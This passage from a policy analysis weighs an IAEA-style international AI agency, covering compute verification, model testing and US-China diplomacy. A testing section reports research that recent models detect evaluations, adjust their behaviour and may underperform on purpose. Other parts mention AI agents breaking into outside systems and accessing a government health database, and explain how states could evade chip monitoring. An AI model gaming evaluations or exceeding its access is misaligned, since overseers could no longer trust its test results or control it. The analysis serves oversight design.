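| Trager and colleagues | Yes, through members' own laws | Depends on standards still to be negotiated | The organisation would review each country | The organisation, by refusing a certificate | Lost exports and perhaps chips |
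| Belfield | Yes, for participating states | Yes, for training above a compute threshold | Audits and a chip registry | The agency, by refusing a certificate | No imports of advanced chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes for compute, less so for research | Chip tracking and inspections | Members, using the technical body's findings | Sanctions, and in extreme cases force |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | No | No | Left to a future institution | Nobody yet | Criticism |
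| Scientists' letter | Not yet, though it seeks compulsory reporting | Partly, for air-gapping and reporting | Independent overseers, not yet chosen | Not settled | Not settled |

### Disputed risks and private developers

Many critics doubt that a nuclear model suits AI. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair defence of studying the IAEA, but anyone who wants to copy the agency has to answer more specific objections.

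Governments agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, whereas experts still disagree about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some understanding of what would make AI stable and why restraint benefits them all.

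LeCun's view only partly conflicts with the scientists' proposal, because common engineering standards would help if poor engineering let the models out. The signatories partly agree with him. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Governments can share incident reports while disagreeing about the risk of extinction, but MIRI's treaty would require them to agree on it, because a government would accept the losses the treaty imposes only if it believed the danger was real.

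Critics also point out that governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI. This objection is weak because treaties routinely oblige states to regulate companies, and the OPCW has inspected private chemical plants since the 1990s. Belfield expects frontier rules to affect only five to ten large companies. The American order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that a government can control a private developer within days when it wants to. AI's many ordinary uses are a more serious difference, because a broad restriction would affect far more businesses than nuclear controls do. All the detailed proposals concentrate on large training runs or the most capable models to reduce this effect, though MIRI's limits are low enough to cover much more.

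### Too slow and too weak?

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, welcomed the aim of the Finnish-Norwegian call but objected that a global agreement would take years. He thinks governments have lost control of companies rather than of a technology, and he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

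The UN's record supports Spielkamp's point about speed. More than three years after Guterres first backed an agency, leaders were asking UN members only to explore one. Robinson, another advocate of an International AI Agency, wants it to exist by 2028. That would be quick even if formal talks began now, since the IAEA's Statute came into force three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and the IAEA took much longer to achieve useful inspections.

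Enforcing existing laws doesn't rule out negotiating new ones, and European regulators cannot fine a developer that stays out of the European market. Belfield addresses the problem of speed by building on what already exists, so the institutes would be testing models long before the agency could inspect data centres. An agency could also keep its thresholds up to date through an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, but this would not help if developers reached a dangerous capability before the agency opened.

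Another objection is that the IAEA itself has sometimes failed. It caught North Korea cheating within months, but North Korea still built a bomb. Trager et al. and Belfield would replace Security Council enforcement with trade penalties that no single country can veto. But chip restrictions would put little pressure on China and almost none on the United States.

An agency might still be useful for warning other governments even if it could not punish a great power. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival powers deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. Such threats would be very dangerous if governments had to guess what their rivals were doing. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty if they could distinguish ordinary AI work from a secret attempt to build superintelligence, but whether they could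 is disputed.

### Who would control the agency?

An agency with real powers, or its leading members, might abuse those powers. Hatz reports the criticism that restricting technology to a "club" of advanced states risks dividing the world permanently, as many countries believe the NPT did. She also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A country that has not yet built a frontier model could see a ceiling on AI training in much the same way.

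AI computing power is distributed very unequally among countries. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the US share of the world's AI computing-cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 percent. Another study he cites found that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips used for AI. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover nearly all the relevant hardware while leaving other governments with little to bargain with. Gomes warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative makes other countries more dependent and pushes some users towards suppliers that nobody monitors. He still favours an institution with functions like the IAEA's, but wants safeguards in the hardware so that models can remain widely available.

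The designs differ in how much power they would concentrate. Trager and colleagues' organisation would issue certificates and would not need to hold any models. MIRI's coalition would decide who could use large numbers of chips and which research was legal, so its leaders would have great influence over science. Belfield's plan also includes a joint project by the United States, its allies and companies to develop frontier AI. He argues that this would be more legitimate than leaving development to one country or a few corporations. Countries outside the alliance would still have good reason to distrust an agency controlled by the same governments as the American-led project.

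Belfield and O'Keefe propose sharing AI's benefits to make the bargain fairer, and the Finnish-Norwegian signatories wanted all regions to have access to trusted evaluation. The NPT contains a similar promise about nuclear technology, and developing countries still complain that suppliers have not kept it. To be credible, an AI agency would have to deliver computing time and technical help before asking poorer countries to accept lasting limits. It could also give them votes on its standards and publish its reasons for refusing a certificate. The United States and China would then have less control over the agency and would be harder to persuade to join.

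## What inspectors of AI could check

An AI agency's inspectors would need something to measure, and most proposals start with compute because the other ingredients of a frontier model are harder to track. Data and algorithms fit on a few disks, and heavy electricity use is not a reliable sign of AI development because many other industries also use a lot of power. Advanced AI chips are easier to track because few companies make them and few own them in large numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips of this class in 2023. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

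The chips also need a lot of power. AI computing capacity is often counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of those 15 million at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 67 megawatts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. A site that uses over 130 megawatts is hard to hide, though its owner could claim that it does something other than train AI.

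### How many chips would have to go missing

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists. The developer has 100,000 chips, and each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

- 5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

If 10 million such chips existed, a government could complete this run in secret by leaving 1 percent of them undeclared. Epoch AI put the world total at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder. It also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were new. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add about 25 million.

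| World stock of H100-equivalents | Share needed for one hidden run | Runs possible at once with 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 percent | 1 |
| 15 million (January 2026) | 0.7 percent | 1, plus half the chips for another |
| 40 million (rough projection for the end of 2026) | 0.25 percent | 4 |

Public estimates are much too rough to reveal a gap of this size. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 chips to about 800,000, although the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. The difference is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four runs. The chips are also hard to locate, because the public map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of global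 AI compute in September 2026.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips.

Inspectors would want a chip registry like the one Belfield proposes, listing each chip's location as well as its owner. Random checks could then detect even a small shortfall. If 0.25 percent of the registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 1,200 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would still have to rule out innocent errors, such as a broken chip that nobody had removed from the registry.

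Random checks cannot find chips that never entered the registry, but rapid growth in sales would reduce the share of the world's compute that comes from older, unregistered chips. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a registry of new chips that began in January 2027 would cover about 60 percent of the world's compute after one year and 85 percent after two. The older chips would still be enough for about 400 runs like the one in the example.

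### Six layers of checking

A registry shows where chips are but not what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how inspectors could find that out. Their working paper for the research institute RAND, which had not been through peer review, adapts the IAEA's approach. Developers and cloud companies would declare their large clusters and how they used them, and inspectors would then establish four things:

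1. Developers did the work they declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody had a large hidden data centre.

The first two concern correctness, and the others concern completeness. A government that wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors could catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, that government would build a hidden data centre.

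Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. The first relies on security features in the chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. With Confidential Computing, two parties can run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. The developer would supply a model, the inspectors would supply a test, and the program would reveal only the result, much as OPCW inspectors can set their instruments to reveal only listed chemicals. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the existing ones.

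The second layer consists of devices on the cables between chips. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and a device that both sides had examined could record the traffic. A small cluster that both sides trusted would then compare the recording with the developer's declaration. Engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use, but they still need a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

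Power meters and other sensors make up the third layer. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would pick one interval, repeat that stretch of training on a trusted cluster and see whether they got the next saved copy. They would also compare the total compute that all the declared jobs should have used with the amount estimated from the sensor readings.

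The third layer has the same weakness as accounting at Japan's Rokkasho plant, where a small percentage error is a large amount of material. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. A 5 percent error there could hide the work of 35,000 H100s, enough to complete the example run in about 14 months.

The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. None needs new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, is a discouraging precedent, because it operated for about sixteen years before a senior scientist defected. Intelligence agencies can work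 without the other side's consent, but other governments cannot easily check their claims, as the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 showed.

Several weak layers of verification can make a fairly strong system. If three layers each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. But the failures may well be related, since a government that intimidates whistleblowers would probably coach its interviewees too.

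### What exists and what is years away

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along. They include these:

| Measure | How it works | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and stores | Usable now | Needs many staff and is not continuous |
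| Power monitoring | Meters or heat images reveal large clusters | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Cloud records | Providers report how many chips customers use and for how long | Usable now | Misses developers' own data centres |
| Chip registry | Each chip has a number and a recorded history | Near-term | Secure identification needs more research |
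| Location checks | Chips answer timed signals | Near-term in software | Strong protection against tampering needs research |
| On-chip metering | Chips count their own operations | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Inspectors repeat samples of a declared run | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |
| Joint control | Several governments must approve a large run before it starts | Speculative | No prototype |

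Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal covers at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a system with several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

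Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. In one test it was right 95 percent of the time, but when violations are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose customers describe 10,000 jobs as ordinary science, and 100 are really AI training. Software that classified 95 percent of each kind correctly would catch 95 of the training jobs but also flag 495 science jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work.

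Secure on-chip measures, which a treaty would need most, are the furthest from use. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to stop an owner from falsifying their readings. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure measures would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the measures would be in place between late 2031 and 2034.

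By then it may be harder to make every chipmaker include them. Ansari expects the leverage that comes from having so few chipmakers to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

Ansari proposes holding the hardware to the IAEA's standard for its seals, which requires that tampering leave evidence but not that it be impossible. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. A flaw secretly built into every chip during design or production would be more dangerous, so inspectors would also have to check how manufacturers make the chips.

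### A threshold that wears away

A compute limit also weakens with time, because developers learn to produce equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log r years:

- at 3 times a year, about 2.1 years
- at 6 times a year, about 1.3 years

After a tenfold fall in the compute needed, developers could match the example model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10,000 chips running for 145 days. If the compute needed fell threefold each year while the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the share of chips that a cheat had to hide would shrink by a factor of 7.5 each year, from 0.25 percent to about 0.0044 percent in two years. To keep a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip, inspectors would then have to check about 67,000 chips at random instead of 1,200.

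Developers can also make models more capable in ways that a limit on training compute does not capture. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of several such loopholes. A developer can train an existing model a little further, transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or let a finished model use more compute on each answer.

Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. But a lower limit covers more people, and Ansari reports Puri's warning that a limit low enough to stop attacks from small AI systems would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

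Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can work indefinitely. They would use inspections to watch the most capable models, so that governments could prepare defences before others caught up. Governments might not have much time. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with public weights was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

### What a chip count leaves out

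Inspectors could count every chip and operation and still not know what a model can do. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and end up with very different models, depending on their data and methods. Baker and colleagues therefore treat choosing the rule as a separate problem, since inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without learning whether the limit prevents any harm.

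Inspectors also learn little from chip counts about how a company uses its models internally. The same chips could serve customers one day and run agents for the company's own researchers the next. Internal use seems to be growing fast. Epoch reported in October 2026 that spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Inspectors who tested only public products would miss this internal use, along with any model the company never released.

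Copied weights are the hardest to track, because copying leaves the original in place and no inventory changes. Plutonium taken from a store, by contrast, leaves a gap in the accounts. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make theft somewhat easier to notice while it is happening, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Running a stolen model for millions of users would still take a lot of chips, which inspectors might notice, but a small group could run it on far fewer. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that takes thousands of chips for months, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even at small scale. Secure chips could help by storing a model's weights encrypted so that only other secure chips could read them, but engineers have yet to perfect this.

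### Testing the model itself

Someone has to test a model to learn what it can do. If the developer runs the tests, outsiders have to take its word for the results, so evaluators from an AI security institute or a private group are the closest thing AI has to inspectors. Their results would count as verification only if the evaluators knew that they had the model the company actually uses, that the tests covered the dangers that matter, and that the model behaved as it would outside the test.

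Confidential computing can let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the questions and preparing the model for them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. Inspectors would still have to link the test to records of what the company ran, so that it could not submit a safer model for testing.

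The second is mostly a scientific problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause because nobody can write a test for a danger they have not thought of. Testing also has a statistical limit. If evaluators run 1,000 independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. If customers use the model a million times a day in similar ways, a rate below that limit could mean up to about 3,000 failures a day.

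The third is the most troubling. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. The 1,000 trials would then show how the model acts when it recognises a test. Rost also argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Rost bases this judgment on other researchers' work rather than a new experiment, and better methods of reading a model's internal workings might change it.

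The problem affects some results more than others. If a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, evaluators know that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. If it fails or refuses, they know much less, because it may have performed below its ability. An agency could therefore rely on tests more to show that a model is dangerous than to certify that it is safe. Baker and colleagues also propose that developers declare records of actual use, which inspectors could compare with the model's behaviour in tests. Those records contain customers' private data, so inspectors would need to use the confidential methods here too.

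Evaluators also need access to models. Under voluntary arrangements, a developer or its government can withhold a model, as AISI found in September 2026. A treaty could make refusing access a breach in itself. The IAEA's board can similarly act when a state keeps inspectors out.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Kilograms, with some measurement error | Individual chips | Known copies only |
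| Does diversion reduce the declared stock? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What physical traces are there? | Radiation, and dust that can last for years | Heat and power use while running | Almost none |
| How much is dangerous? | An amount that physics keeps roughly constant | Fewer chips each year | Possibly one copy |

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because they do not dissolve in acid or collect in pipes, and each can have its own serial number. But verifying every chip in a declared data centre would establish much less than weighing every container of plutonium, as IAEA inspectors do. Plutonium is harmless while it stays under seal, whereas someone can use a chip to break the rules without removing it from its rack. Even declared AI sites therefore need something closer to continuous monitoring.

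Past AI training would also be harder to check than past nuclear work. IAEA inspectors worked out from the age of North Korea's plutonium that the country had processed more than it admitted. Once a training run ends, the heat is gone and the chips look the same as before. Inspectors who arrived later would depend on power records, logs that the developer could have altered, and people who had worked on the run.

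AI inspectors would also have less warning of a breach than nuclear inspectors. No single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents until September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the largest site's capacity has since doubled about every seven months. A government that took over a declared site the size of New Carlisle could finish the example run in about three weeks, less than the month the IAEA allows for detecting the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium.

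### The strongest cases against and for

Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. If this method scales up, inspectors could no longer look for one enormous building. Ansari thinks frontier training could stop being physically visible within a decade.

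Spreading a training run over many sites leaves no single large building to find, but the run still needs as many chips, so a good chip registry would still help. The models trained this way are also small. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the example run. So Mueller's argument is stronger against a low limit such as MIRI's than against one set near the frontier, although efficiency gains will gradually make it apply more widely.

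Mauricio Baker, who led the RAND paper, concluded in an earlier study that "with certain preparations" the challenges would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. In the RAND paper, he and his colleagues found a plausible but untested way to address every practical obstacle they identified. However, they say that cheats could probably get around the chip features, cable devices and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

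Baker's conclusion is believable for the largest training runs, provided governments pay for the preparations and start soon. Until the new hardware is ready, inspectors could count chips, visit sites, read power meters and interview staff. These checks would probably expose a large undeclared data centre. To learn what happened inside a declared one, however, inspectors would rely heavily on the developer's records and on employees willing to talk.

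## Whether the United States and China would accept inspection

Inspectors can count chips and read power meters only in countries that let them in. The United States and China matter far more than other countries for frontier AI because together they have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to figures Gomes cites. Each can veto Security Council sanctions against itself, and chip restrictions would probably not hurt either enough to make it accept inspection. An agency could therefore inspect their developers only if both governments agreed.

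### The American objections

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February 2026, objecting to bureaucracy and central control. That month, the American mission to the UN also opposed the appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The diplomat Lauren Lovelace told the General Assembly that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" because authoritarian regimes might influence them, according to AP (2026). The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the Americans also invoked sovereignty and argued that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition" this century.

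President Trump holds the same position. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. In November, at a summit of Pacific Rim governments in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

The objections about bureaucracy and sovereignty are probably negotiable. The United States already lets IAEA inspectors into civil nuclear plants and OPCW inspectors into private chemical plants, although Congress gave the president the power to refuse some chemical inspections. Competition is the harder problem, because a government that believes it is ahead has more to lose from a common limit than its rivals do. Trump told the UN in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay ahead, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

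The White House is also wary of foreign testers. It held up even Britain's tests in September, and persuading it to accept inspectors who answer to a body that includes China would be much harder. It does accept some outside checking under the White House accord, but the companies made that promise to their own government.

A different president might be more flexible. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that in March 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted unanimously. But the resolution was not binding, so it is weak evidence that any American government would admit inspectors.

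### What China supports

China, by contrast, wants the UN to have a leading role. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. CNews reports that he accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. It started with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- and middle-income. According to Mills, it concentrates on technology transfer and development. He mentions no power to inspect, and such a power would be of limited use in a group with few frontier developers. The organisation appeals to countries that other arrangements have left out. Mills cites a 2024 count by the UN's advisory body on AI, which found that 118 countries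 belonged to none of the major governance initiatives.

China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as no UN body can enter a Chinese data centre. It does not appear to have offered such access, and it has not backed a slowdown. China would find a ceiling on training especially hard to accept, because if the United States is ahead, the ceiling could preserve the American lead. Fu's complaint about monopoly would then apply to the treaty itself. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

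### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the two governments have moved faster than those at the UN. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Relations were tense, however. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

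After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in earlier talks. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

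After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that this agreement is not in any written statement from the talks.

| Step | How it became public | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between governments, May 2026 | China's Foreign Ministry confirmed it | What the talks should produce |
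| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Topics, participants and any follow-up |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview with CNBC | The wording, and which decisions it covers |

None of these steps provides for inspection. Nor have the governments announced any way to declare a breach or any penalty for one.

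The incident channel could still be useful. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If an American company's agent accessed a Chinese ministry's database, officials in Beijing might think the American government had attacked them. A quick message could calm them if they believed it, but they would have no way to check it, and a government that had ordered an attack would send the same message.

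The Shenzhen understanding would be even harder to verify. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine counts as "involved" in the decision, and outsiders cannot see how a command centre works. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

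In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. Yet a year later the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with Russia, Britain and France also opposed. The American government seems more willing to make such promises directly to China than through the UN.

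### The panel, the dialogue and the November vote

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The consensus ended in February, when the United States demanded a vote on the panel's 40 proposed members and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted for the proposed members.

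The panel reviews existing research and issues a report every year. It has two American and two Chinese members. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. If the United States objects to a panel that only summarises research, it would presumably object more strongly to one that sent inspectors into data centres.

France brought the subject to the Security Council on 23 September. It argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks and therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. At the meeting, Kratsios warned that dialogue must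 not "drift toward global governance".

Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." An opinion article in IPS Journal uses this remark to argue that a new AI institution should have its own technical experts. It cites the OECD's convention against bribery, under which experts assess each country and members approve the results by "consensus minus one", so a single country cannot block criticism of itself. But a country would first have to join the AI institution, and the article offers no way to make the United States or China join.

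In November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the dialogue. The draft affirmed a central role for the UN in discussing civil AI and opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with China, India and Brazil in favour, according to the Russian agency TASS on 72news.ru (2026).

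Reports differ on the number of abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42, as does TASS. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN, but reports the same number for a separate vote on trade, so it may have confused the two. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

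The result is a poor guide to how many governments would support inspection. The European governments that voted against the draft had supported the scientific panel in February. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada said its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Many of the draft's supporters probably voted for it to gain access to AI, since it called for wider access for developing countries and did not propose inspectors.

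### Does rivalry rule out inspection?

Pessimists can point to the trade-off between transparency and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. American officials who accuse China of stealing frontier AI would not want Chinese inspectors near a model's weights, and Chinese officials would worry about American spies. Each government would also suspect the other of cheating if it thought a short lead could become permanent.

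The Cold War is the best evidence that rivals can accept inspection. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and did not ban underground tests. In the 1970s they limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

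The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other. Inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. By mid-1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They were rivals when they signed, but each feared the other's missiles and could remove them only by giving up its own.

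This is strong evidence that rivalry alone does not rule out inspection, but the timing is discouraging. The missile treaty came 41 years after Baruch's speech, and only after a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Berkowitz notes that some people liken the new AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later, but they took another 24 years to agree to admit missile inspectors. China took no part in these treaties, though it hosts OPCW inspections of its chemical industry.

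The United States and the Soviet Union also had roughly equal nuclear forces by the 1970s and could count them. In AI, the American government believes it is ahead, and there is no agreed measure of the gap. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model, so the United States and China could not put off on-site inspection for as long as the Cold War superpowers did.

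Fear could make both governments more willing to accept inspection. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the AI incident channel followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. A worse accident might persuade both governments that an uncontrolled model anywhere threatens them more than inspectors do, but each might also blame the other for the accident. For now, neither government seems frightened enough to let the other inspect its developers, and inspections look unlikely within the next few years.

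### Chips as a bargaining counter

The United States has AI chips that China wants. It restricts China's access to the best ones but allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 and about the same computing speed. The United States could offer to sell more chips if China declared where they are and allowed visits to count them.

China has accepted limited American inspections before, when its companies' supplies depended on them. Under a 2004 understanding, Chinese officials let American export officers visit some Chinese companies to check how they use American goods. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department threatened to blacklist companies whose government kept blocking such visits. By December it had completed enough checks to remove about two dozen Chinese organisations from a warning list. But the visits covered particular goods at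 particular companies and gave China no right to inspect anything in the United States.

Export controls also reduce trust. Chinese officials can present them as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, so they may see a safety inspection as a way to enforce the controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. Location checks on chips are among the most practical tools for AI inspectors, but it will be hard to persuade China to accept them while the same data could help American prosecutors find smuggled chips.

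American export controls push China to make more of its own chips, which would weaken an American offer of chips in exchange for inspection over time. China would also have to trust Washington to keep supplying chips after the inspections, and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 gives it reason to doubt that.

Washington could reduce this risk by delivering chips in stages as inspectors completed their visits, and by accepting the same visits at American data centres. Accepting inspections would be difficult for an administration that objects even to a UN panel of scientists. But if only China were inspected, it would be accepting American export checks rather than a safety agreement between equals, and the largest share of the world's AI chips, which is in American data centres, would remain uninspected.
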